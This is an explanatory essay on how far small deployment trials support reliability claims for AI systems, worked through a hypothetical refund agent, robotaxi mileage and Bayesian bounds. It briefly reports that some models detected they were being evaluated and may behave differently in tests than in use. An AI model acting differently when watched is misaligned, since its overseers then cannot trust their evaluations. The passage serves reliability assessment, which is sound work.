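# What limited real-world deployment data can show about an AI system's reliability

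## What a field record is and what it is asked to prove

Developers often deploy a new AI system on a small scale before they release it widely. A robotaxi company carries passengers on a few streets, or a hospital runs a diagnostic model in one clinic. A field record is the evidence from such a trial. It covers how much real work the system did, under what conditions, and what failures observers counted. If little went wrong, the developer may describe the system as "tested in deployment". Customers and regulators then have to judge how far the record supports a claim that the system is reliable.

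A hypothetical refund pilot shows the difficulty. A retailer tests an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) on refund requests. The agent reads each request, looks up the order and prepares a payment, which an employee checks before it goes out. Over 3,000 requests, no wrong payment goes out. The retailer now plans to drop the check and have the agent handle 1,000,000 requests a year, which is nearly as many each day as in the whole pilot.

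The firm now knows that the agent and the staff together sent out no wrong payments in 3,000 requests. Its plan depends on how the agent will perform alone on future requests. The record supplies only part of the argument needed to predict that performance from the past result.

### Exposure, failure and reliability

Exposure is the amount of observed real use. The unit varies with the system: miles for a vehicle, patients for a diagnostic model, requests for the refund agent. A failure is an outcome that counts as wrong or harmful under a rule stated in advance. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, and a system is reliable for a particular use if this rate is low enough for that use. An error rate of one in 10,000 might be acceptable to a retailer but far too high for a machine that doses drugs.

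A count of failures means little without a measure of how much the system was used. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) examined 479 "disengagements", events in which a test vehicle left autonomous mode, from four companies' testing on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. Collections of AI incidents usually don't record how much the systems were used, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, not to compute failure rates.

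The rule for failure needs equal care. Suppose the retailer counts a payment as a failure if it is for the wrong amount, goes to the wrong account or breaks the refund policy. An agent that turned down every request would have a perfect record, because it would never pay anyone. If the retailer wants to know whether the agent does its job, it also has to count wrongful refusals, which a check on outgoing payments would miss.

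Pan and colleagues would also count it as a failure when a system reaches the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by breaching privacy or taking an action it had no authority to take. They treat it as reliable behaviour when a system lacks the grounds for an answer and hands the case to a person. That is sensible, but it changes which cases the record covers. If the refund agent passed 500 of its 3,000 requests to staff, the record of its own decisions covers the other 2,500, which were probably easier. The firm should decide how to count all these cases before the trial starts, because anyone who has seen the outcomes can find a reason to exclude an awkward one.

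Their definition of reliability also includes a stated period and stated operating conditions, so "The agent is reliable" is an incomplete claim. Evidence can support or undermine a more specific one, such as "The agent will send out fewer than one wrong payment per 10,000 requests in this shop, under this refund policy, over the next year."

### Reliability, capability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it is almost certain (99.999%) to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. One success is enough to demonstrate capability, but a firm that processes refunds needs the agent to succeed every time, or very nearly.

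In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, and repeated the tasks with reworded instructions and with simulated faults in the agents' tools. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose much less than accuracy did.

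One of the two test sets simulates a customer service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, although the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The test set had only 26 usable tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes refund agents tend to make than to how often they would make them in a real shop.

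Safety concerns whether failures cause harm, and how much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A system can have either reliability or safety without the other. An agent that overpays by a few pence on one request in fifty is unreliable but nearly harmless. If an agent works without fault for a year and then publishes every customer's bank details, it is unsafe despite its tiny failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

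A field record without failures is mainly evidence about reliability. It is evidence about safety only to the extent that harmful failures would have been common enough to appear during the trial.

### Ways of collecting field data

Controlled tests before release leave gaps that only real use can fill. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. An AI system may produce different outputs from the same input, and a test cannot reproduce all the ways people will use it. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers can collect field data in several ways, which differ mainly in who acts on the system's output.

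In **silent running**, the system processes live cases alongside the existing process, and nobody acts on its output. Medical researchers call this a silent trial or a shadow trial (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). It can reveal that live inputs differ from the data the developers tested the system on.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a children's hospital in Toronto. A model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing scores 0.50. The team then ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, and its score fell to 0.50.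 At the threshold in use, it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team suspected that the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney had lowered the model's score, but adjusting for both barely helped. The larger problem was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. A retrained model then scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. More testing on the original images could not have exposed the fault, and no clinician had acted on a bad prediction in the meantime.

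Silent running cannot show how people respond to the system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that hid the AI system's outputs from radiologists. This removed the risk that they would rely on the tool too heavily, but also made it impossible to observe whether they would.

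A **pilot** is real use that the developer or the customer deliberately limits in place, users, time or powers. The outputs have consequences, so observers can see how people react to them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that users may change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find unintended uses for it. Unlike a fixed set of test requests, customers adapt, so those who discover that a certain story always wins a refund will tell it again.

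In a **randomised field trial**, chance decides which cases, people or sites get the system and which do not. Comparing the groups shows how the system affects outcomes, such as whether patients recover sooner. A laboratory test of the model's accuracy cannot show this. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends such trials for medical AI but acknowledges that they are expensive. The retailer could run one cheaply by randomly assigning half its requests to the agent and half to staff.

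In a **staged rollout**, the developer releases the system to a growing share of users and decides at each step whether to continue. The growing volume brings in situations too uncommon for a small trial and strains the people around the system in ways that no laboratory reproduces. The workshop participants and literature that Rao and colleagues drew on describe how hard it is to sustain human review when a rollout moves fast.

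**Post-deployment monitoring** means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a released system behaves. It can detect changes that occur after pre-release testing ends, such as new kinds of customer or a revised product range. The methods are still immature. Participants in the same workshops complained that they had no trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure.

The retailer has run a pilot in which the agent could not release money by itself, and now proposes to go straight to full, unchecked use.

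### Six premises between the record and the claim

Statisticians sometimes model the inference from a record to a claim as drawing balls from an urn. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) applies this model to software. Each ball is an input, and the urn holds the same mix of inputs that the software will meet in use. If an assessor draws many balls and none produces a failure, the assessor can put an upper limit on the share of inputs that cause failures.

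The limit applies only to the population the assessor sampled. Ashmore therefore states three conditions: the test inputs must follow the distribution of inputs in operation, the test hardware must faithfully replicate the real hardware, and the assessor must have a way to check each result. He leaves aside mistakes in the requirements and interactions between software and people. An assessment of an AI agent in a working business has to account for those interactions and for changes to the software. The argument then has six premises.

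1. **There was enough exposure.** The 3,000 requests have to exclude every failure rate that the firm could not accept at 1,000,000 requests a year. With no failures seen, they still leave open a rate of about 1 in 1,000.
2. **Conditions resembled those of later use.** If the pilot ran in a quiet month on orders from one country, it may have contained few of the disputed returns that follow Christmas.
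3. **The system worked as it will work later, without extra help.** Staff checked each payment in the pilot and will not do so afterwards. If they corrected some of the payments, the clean result is partly theirs.
4. **People noticed the failures that occurred.** A tired checker may approve a wrong payment, and a customer who has received too much money seldom complains.
5. **The system is still the same one.** The firm may have changed the agent's instructions since the pilot, or the supplier may have replaced the underlying model. Pan and colleagues hold that after any such change the firm must retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.
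6. **The comparator is fair.** The comparator is the performance against which the firm judges the record, such as the error rate of its own staff. The comparison misleads if the staff's figure comes from harder requests or from a stricter count of errors.

Each premise can fail while the other five hold. A much better pilot might sample 300,000 requests from a full year, with no staff check beforehand and a complete audit afterwards. If the supplier replaced the model a week later, the fifth premise would still fail. Strengthening one premise also doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Collecting ten times as many requests from the same quiet month would show the firm little about how the system performs in busier months.

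Calculations of how much exposure is enough usually rest on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the requests are independent draws from the urn. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software whose probability of failure is too high can still be very likely to get through long testing without a failure. A single practice can also affect two premises at once. In the refund pilot, the staff check stops wrong payments and is also the main way anyone would learn of them, so when the firm drops the check, it loses both a safeguard against wrong payments and its main way of detecting them.

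If a premise fails, the agent may still be excellent, but the firm has less reason to believe so than the figure of 3,000 suggests. The firm can run another trial to test the doubtful premise, or it can make a weaker claim. For example, "With staff checking each payment, the agent sends out few wrong payments on requests like these" needs far less support from the record than the plan for 1,000,000 unchecked requests. The following sections discuss the premises in the order listed, starting with what 3,000 requests without a failure can rule out.

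## How much a run without failures shows

To see what exposure alone can establish, we assume that the retailer's other five premises are true, and therefore that staff will keep checking payments. We also assume that each request has the same small probability p of ending in a wrong payment, whatever happened on earlier requests.

### The rule of three

The chance that one request goes right is 1 − p, so the chance that n requests in a row go right is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

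(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For the refund pilot, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 1,000,000 requests a year, the retailer can't rule out about 1,000 wrong payments.

The bound is not a forecast. Several very different failure rates could easily have produced the same record:

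| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 requests without a failure | Wrong payments expected in 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

With a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, more than a third of such pilots would finish without a failure. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, the retailer's result would be only about 2.6 times as likely, even though there would be more than 300 fewer wrong payments a year.

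The 95% figure means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5% of pilots this size would end without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand. To support a claim of fewer than one wrong payment per 10,000 requests, the retailer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure, ten times as many as it has.

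### What one or two failures change

If one wrong payment had gone out, the statistician would look for the failure rate at which the chance of seeing one failure or none is 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 4.7, or about 6.3 for two failures.

| Wrong payments in 3,000 requests | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments a year at that rate | Requests needed to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000 |
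|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 1,600 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 2,100 | 6,300 |

A single wrong payment raises the bound by more than half, which gives a firm a strong motive to explain the case away.

Refuting a claim of reliability can take far fewer requests than confirming it. Suppose the retailer claims a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, and two of the first 100 requests end in wrong payments. At the claimed rate, the chance of two or more failures in 100 requests is about 0.5%, so the retailer can already reject its claim. Confirming it would take 3,000 requests without a failure.

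This reasoning holds only if the retailer had planned to examine the first 100 requests. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 23% chance that two failures will fall within 100 requests of each other somewhere in a run of 3,000, so a critic who finds such a pair by searching the record afterwards has shown very little.

### The mileage needed for self-driving cars

When failures are rare, the same arithmetic requires far more data. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Its benchmarks are the rates for human drivers in the United States in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The report answers three questions for each kind of event. The times in brackets are for a fleet of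 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many miles without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than the human one? | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| How many miles would it take to estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20%, with 95% confidence? | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
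| How many miles would it take to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that the rate is 20% better than the human one? | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row comes from the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. This assumes the best case, in which the cars never fail. For the second question, the estimate is precise enough only after about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

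In the third row, 80% power means that if the cars really are 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of showing it. The required distance grows quickly as the two rates get closer, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement in the death rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can err in either direction. If it fails to show that a car is safer than human drivers, people go on dying in crashes the car would have avoided.

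Google's self-driving fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven much further, and a later section compares its record with that of human drivers. Even so, *CUBICS* (2026) treats mileage alone as an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare. It proposes a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components situation by situation.

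The results also depend on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the refund pilot would support a bound of about 1 in 4,300. A firm that quotes a bound should therefore state the confidence level too.

Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, called the figure of 400 years "silly" in an online discussion among safety specialists in December 2025, arguing that a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what would justify allowing mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass operation, so its mileage can show whether that decision was right only after the public has borne the risk.

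### Very low failure rates

Some industries set targets far below the death rate on the roads. For civil airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running on 1,000 aircraft. The target is not excessive, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

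Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could establish such rates for software by testing. They considered targets between one failure in 10 million and one in a billion, on missions of one to ten hours. Assessors who only observe a program's outputs need more testing than anyone can carry out. Engineers can also run several versions of a program side by side and calculate the reliability of the whole from a statistical model of its parts. Butler and Finelli concluded that this too takes an impractical amount of testing, because engineers need evidence for the model itself.

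Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty either. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability by less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so records from before and after the repair are harder to combine.

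Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that Western aviation authorities ask developers to show that they followed demanding engineering practices, not to prove statistically that design faults will rarely cause catastrophe. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of high-quality production and independent checks, including statistical testing. It has usually applied this approach to systems that have less extreme reliability targets and are each one of several layers of protection.

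The retailer's position is much easier. At full volume, 30,000 requests would arrive in about 11 days. If staff checked payments for that long and found no failures, the retailer could support its claim of fewer than one wrong payment per 10,000 requests, assuming the other premises hold. When the target is moderate and the task is high-volume, a firm can check enough requests quickly and has little excuse for stopping at 3,000.

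### Starting from near-ignorance

The calculations so far use only the record. Bayesian statistics also uses a prior, which is the probability an assessor gives to each possible failure rate before seeing the record, based on the evidence available then. The assessor then adjusts each probability according to how likely the record would be if that rate were the true one. The adjusted probabilities form the posterior.

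Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to work out what someone who starts with almost no information can conclude from a run without failures. Let r be the failure rate per hour, and suppose the assessor starts by treating every value of r as equally plausible. The probability that a system with rate r runs for t hours without failure is e^(−rt). After t hours without failure, the posterior density for r is therefore t × e^(−rt), where the factor t makes the total probability one.

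To find the chance of another s hours without failure, the assessor averages e^(−rs) over this posterior. The integral of t × e^(−rt) × e^(−rs) over all positive values of r is:

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the result is one half. So someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system's reliability, and then watches it run for a year without failure, can give only even odds that it will run for another year without failure.

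For the refund pilot, the corresponding chance of no wrong payments is 90% over the next 333 requests, 50% over the next 3,000, and only about 0.3% over a full year of 1,000,000. A retailer that can tolerate a few wrong payments need not worry about the full-year figure, but it is the one that matters to an operator whose first failure could kill someone.

### What a prior adds

Assessors rarely start with no information about a system. Two managers at the retailer might both think that the agent's failure rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. One has seen thorough tests of the agent and is 90% confident that the lower rate is correct. The other has seen only a sales presentation and is 10% confident that it is. The probability of handling 3,000 requests without a failure is 97% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher. Such a run should raise the first manager's confidence in the lower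 rate to over 99%, and the second's to about 68%.

The result also depends on which higher failure rate they consider. If the alternative to 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 5,000, the same record raises their confidence only to about 94% and 16%, because a pilot of this size would often have no failures even at the higher rate.

A full Bayesian assessment needs a probability for every range of possible failure rates. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that assessors can seldom justify so much detail. Assessors may choose a probability distribution because it is mathematically convenient, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for. A long record with many failures would outweigh those assumptions, but when there are few failures or none, they can largely determine the result.

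*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that gets round this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the claim being assessed.

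For a record without failures, Zhao and colleagues show what this worst prior looks like. It places the 90% exactly at the goal, with no credit for anything better, and the remaining 10% at a rate just too high for the claim to be true. A much higher rate would probably have revealed itself during the trial, but one just above the claimed limit could stay hidden for longest. If c is the confidence in a goal g before the trial, then after n clean trials the confidence that the rate is below a limit p is:

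c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the retailer wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and its engineers aimed for 1 in 1,000,000. A pilot of 3,000 requests without a failure hardly changes how confident the retailer should be in the claim. If it was 90% confident beforehand that the engineers had met their goal, its confidence in the claim rises to only about 92%. If it was 10% confident, that figure is 13%.

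Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question about deaths. They imagined a developer aiming for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the developer has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, and RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

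The reduction in required miles disappears quickly if people die. Zhao and colleagues also considered a claim of no more than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles to support this claim with 95% confidence. That is about three times as many as with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. No amount of failure-free driving would let the assessor justify a rate lower than the original engineering goal, because nothing in the prior supports one.

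### How far earlier evidence can be trusted

Strigini's main objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a self-driving car on the road without simulations, design reviews and safety precautions, so few regulators would ask what its mileage shows on its own. The objection also applies to the retailer, which presumably tested the agent on old requests before letting it handle new ones.

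Strigini acknowledges that when the earlier evidence is included, confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the difference between 69 million and 476 million miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed at the start. If that belief was unfounded, the shorter road test is unjustified. Assessments of this kind have gone badly wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

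Even a modest doubt about a claim of high reliability can greatly raise the estimated risk. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap is 1 in 10 million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average, weighted by probability, is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the 1 in 100 figure is right. To reduce the risk, the assessor has to gather evidence against that figure, because lowering the 1 in 10 million figure would make almost no difference.

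Strong prior confidence is especially hard to justify for systems that learn from data. Engineers can check conventional software against a precise specification and sometimes prove parts of it correct. Zhao and colleagues observe that engineers lack comparable proof for the machine-learning software at the core of a self-driving car. They suggest that confidence might instead rest on a simpler safety system that monitors the car and can bring it to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this system by established methods if it doesn't use machine learning.

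Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini are more cautious about such monitors, because a dangerous situation may be hard for the monitor to detect and stopping may not resolve it. They also argue that assessors can't estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the vehicle it protects, because the monitor's value depends on which mistakes that vehicle makes.

The retailer could add a comparable safeguard, such as a fixed rule in its payment software that blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. If engineers tested this rule thoroughly, the retailer would have good reason to expect almost no refunds above that limit. The rule would not stop the agent from refunding the full price to someone who was owed nothing. The retailer can therefore defend a strong prior that oversized refunds will be rare, but only a much weaker one about other failures, so it should assess them separately.

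### When requests are not independent

All these calculations treat each request as an independent trial, but in practice failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons. Similar inputs in a row may trigger the same fault. One failure can leave the software in a corrupted state that makes another more likely. Conditions can also deteriorate, as when a sudden change on the road causes a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row.

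Refund requests have similar links. If a batch of kettles is faulty, hundreds of customers may send nearly the same message, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle them all correctly. The later messages then add little evidence. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry about the same information. For n cases in groups of m, the usual formula is:

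n / [1 + (m − 1)k]

Here k measures how closely outcomes within a group agree. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the whole group always succeeds or fails together. Suppose the 3,000 requests fall into 300 groups of ten. If k is 0.5, the requests carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180, or about 5,500 wrong payments a year. If k is 1, the effective sample is only 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. The formula was not designed for records without failures, so these corrections are rough.

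Researchers who test AI agents face the same problem when they create many test cases from a few original tasks. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, estimates the uncertainty of its results by repeatedly drawing random samples from 76 original tasks and including every case derived from each task drawn. This method works only when some cases have failed. Resampling a record without failures produces only more records without failures, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

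Salako and Zhao represent clustering as the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. When failures are rare overall, their formula implies that a clean run of n trials carries about as much information as n multiplied by one minus that probability independent trials. If half of all failures were immediately followed by another, the retailer's 3,000 requests would count as about 1,500. The retailer can't estimate this probability from its own record, because the record contains no failures. It has to judge the probability from how the requests arose, for example by counting how many different products and types of complaint they involved.

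Doubt about independence can also mean that a longer run without failures eventually lowers confidence. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that successive outcomes were positively correlated. As the software ran without failure, the assessors' conservative confidence in its reliability rose to a peak, then began to fall towards zero.

A simplified version of the refund case shows why. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the agent's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and that requests are independent. It assigns 5% to an unacceptable rate just above 1 in 10,000, also with independent requests, and the remaining 5% to that same rate with outcomes so closely linked that the whole trial succeeds or fails together. After 20,000 requests without a failure, its confidence in the low rate rises from 90% to about 93%. That confidence falls to 87% after 100,000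 such requests and to 47% after 300,000.

An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 requests should fail about three times in 300,000 independent requests. If the outcomes were closely linked, the trial could easily have no failures, however long it lasted. A run of this length without a failure is therefore evidence against the retailer's first explanation, which assumed independent requests. Outcomes could be linked, as Salako and Zhao mention, because the requests are all of one easy type or because the people checking the results can't recognise a failure.

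This fall in confidence depends on what the assessor assumes. Salako and Zhao show that confidence levels off instead of collapsing if the assessor thinks the software might contain no faults, because a perfect record is then no longer suspicious. That assumption may suit a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but they don't consider it plausible for a self-driving car's software. They also find that a few isolated failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than none would, because failures separated by long successful runs are evidence that outcomes are not closely linked.

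The effect hardly matters for the refund pilot, where, in the example, 3,000 clean requests would raise confidence from 90% to 91%. It matters more to a firm that reports hundreds of thousands of tasks without an error. Before accepting such a record as proof of quality, the firm should find out whether its tasks were varied and whether its checks work.

When failures do occur, counting them may not be enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. So the retailer should record when each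 failure happened and whether it was a wrong payment or a wrongful refusal.

### Expanding in stages

If a firm cannot collect enough evidence before release, a staged rollout lets it limit the risk while it collects more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "bootstrapping" confidence, because each stage without a mishap helps to justify a somewhat larger stage.

Their method estimates how much further the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. They call this amount the confidence horizon. Estimating it is a more limited task than showing that the long-run failure rate is low enough. A developer might, for example, claim a 90% probability that a fleet will cause no accident during the next year. Such a claim is easier to support than one about the fleet's whole lifetime, and it may be all a regulator needs to permit another year of operation.

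The horizon depends strongly on the prior. If the retailer starts from near-ignorance and will accept a 10% chance of any wrong payment in the next stage, its 3,000 clean requests justify only another 333. If it could defend 90% confidence, before the run, that the agent never makes such a mistake, a conservative calculation would put the chance of another 3,000 clean requests at 97% or more. Evidence for that belief would be hard to find for an agent built on a language model.

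A horizon in requests or miles also has to be converted into time. At full volume, the retailer would use up 333 requests in about three hours. Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon in months extends more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size, because a growing fleet drives more each month. The developer can control the risk by adjusting the rate of growth. The researchers expect the approach to be easiest for small numbers of vehicles doing limited work in protected places, such as trucks in a mine, and hardest for cars sold to millions of people.

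The calculation also assumes that each stage resembles the ones before it. A move to another city or season may break this assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the conservative method to such moves.

The retailer could size each stage to produce no more than about ten wrong payments on average, even at the highest failure rate not yet ruled out. Trying to avoid every wrong payment is probably the wrong aim. With a bound of 1 in 1,000, the next stage could cover 10,000 requests. If none led to a wrong payment, the total of 13,000 would lower the bound to about 1 in 4,300 and allow a stage of about 43,000. If that stage and two more, of about 188,000 and 814,000 requests, also produced no wrong payments, the total would pass 1,000,000. If a wrong payment did go out, the retailer would recalculate the bound and make the next stage smaller.

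A robotaxi company cannot plan the same way, because it cannot accept ten deaths in a stage. It has to expand more slowly or find strong evidence of safety from sources other than driving on roads.

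## Failures too rare for the trial to contain

A small robotaxi pilot would probably finish without a death even if its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The same problem arises whenever a failure is rare compared with the length of the trial, and it becomes serious when the failure is also severe.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure has probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that a trial of n uses shows it at least once is:

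1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure with a probability of one in a million, the results are:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (the refund pilot) | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

A pilot of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Not seeing the failure in the pilot is therefore almost as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't, and should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether it exists. A billion uses would produce about 1,000 cases, and that many uses is realistic because people send language models billions of queries a day.

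Language models add a further difficulty because they can respond differently each time they receive the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave one response to each, choosing the most likely next word at every step. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 of its responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

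Another model judged which responses were harmful, and some of the increase may come from its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would, by the formula above, flag 63% of requests through those mistakes alone. Mistakes probably don't explain the whole increase, because the figure for another tested model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 18%. A field record usually contains one response to each request, so a good response is weak evidence that the system would handle the same request well next time.

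### Frequency and harm

The refund pilot's upper bound of 1 in 1,000 limits how often the agent fails, but not how much each failure costs.

Suppose the agent overpays by £30 on one request in 3,000. Over the 1,000,000 requests it handles in a year, it would make about 333 overpayments and lose about £10,000. Suppose each request also carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will send every customer's bank details to a stranger, costing the firm £5 million. Such a leak would happen once a year on average, so the expected loss from leaks is 500 times the loss from overpayments.

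The pilot has a 63% chance of revealing the overpayments and a 0.3% chance of revealing the leak. If the firm then eliminated every overpayment, its expected losses would fall by only 0.2%. Even if the chance of a leak were one in 100 million, so that 99 years in 100 passed without one, leaks would cost an average of £50,000 a year, five times as much as the overpayments.

To bound the harm, the firm has to multiply its bound on the frequency of failures by the most that a single failure can cost. It can't get that maximum from a record without failures, but it can sometimes get it from the system's design. If the agent can't access the customer file, a fixed rule limits each refund to the price of the order, and no order exceeds £200, then 1,000 wrong refunds would cost at most £200,000. Where the firm can't limit the damage this way, it needs a way to estimate failures it has never seen.

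### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A response either shows a harmful behaviour or doesn't, so a test of 1,000 queries with no failures produces 1,000 identical results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that a random response will show the behaviour. The direct way is to draw many responses and count. The researchers call the result the query's elicitation probability.
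2. Keep the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment will contain.

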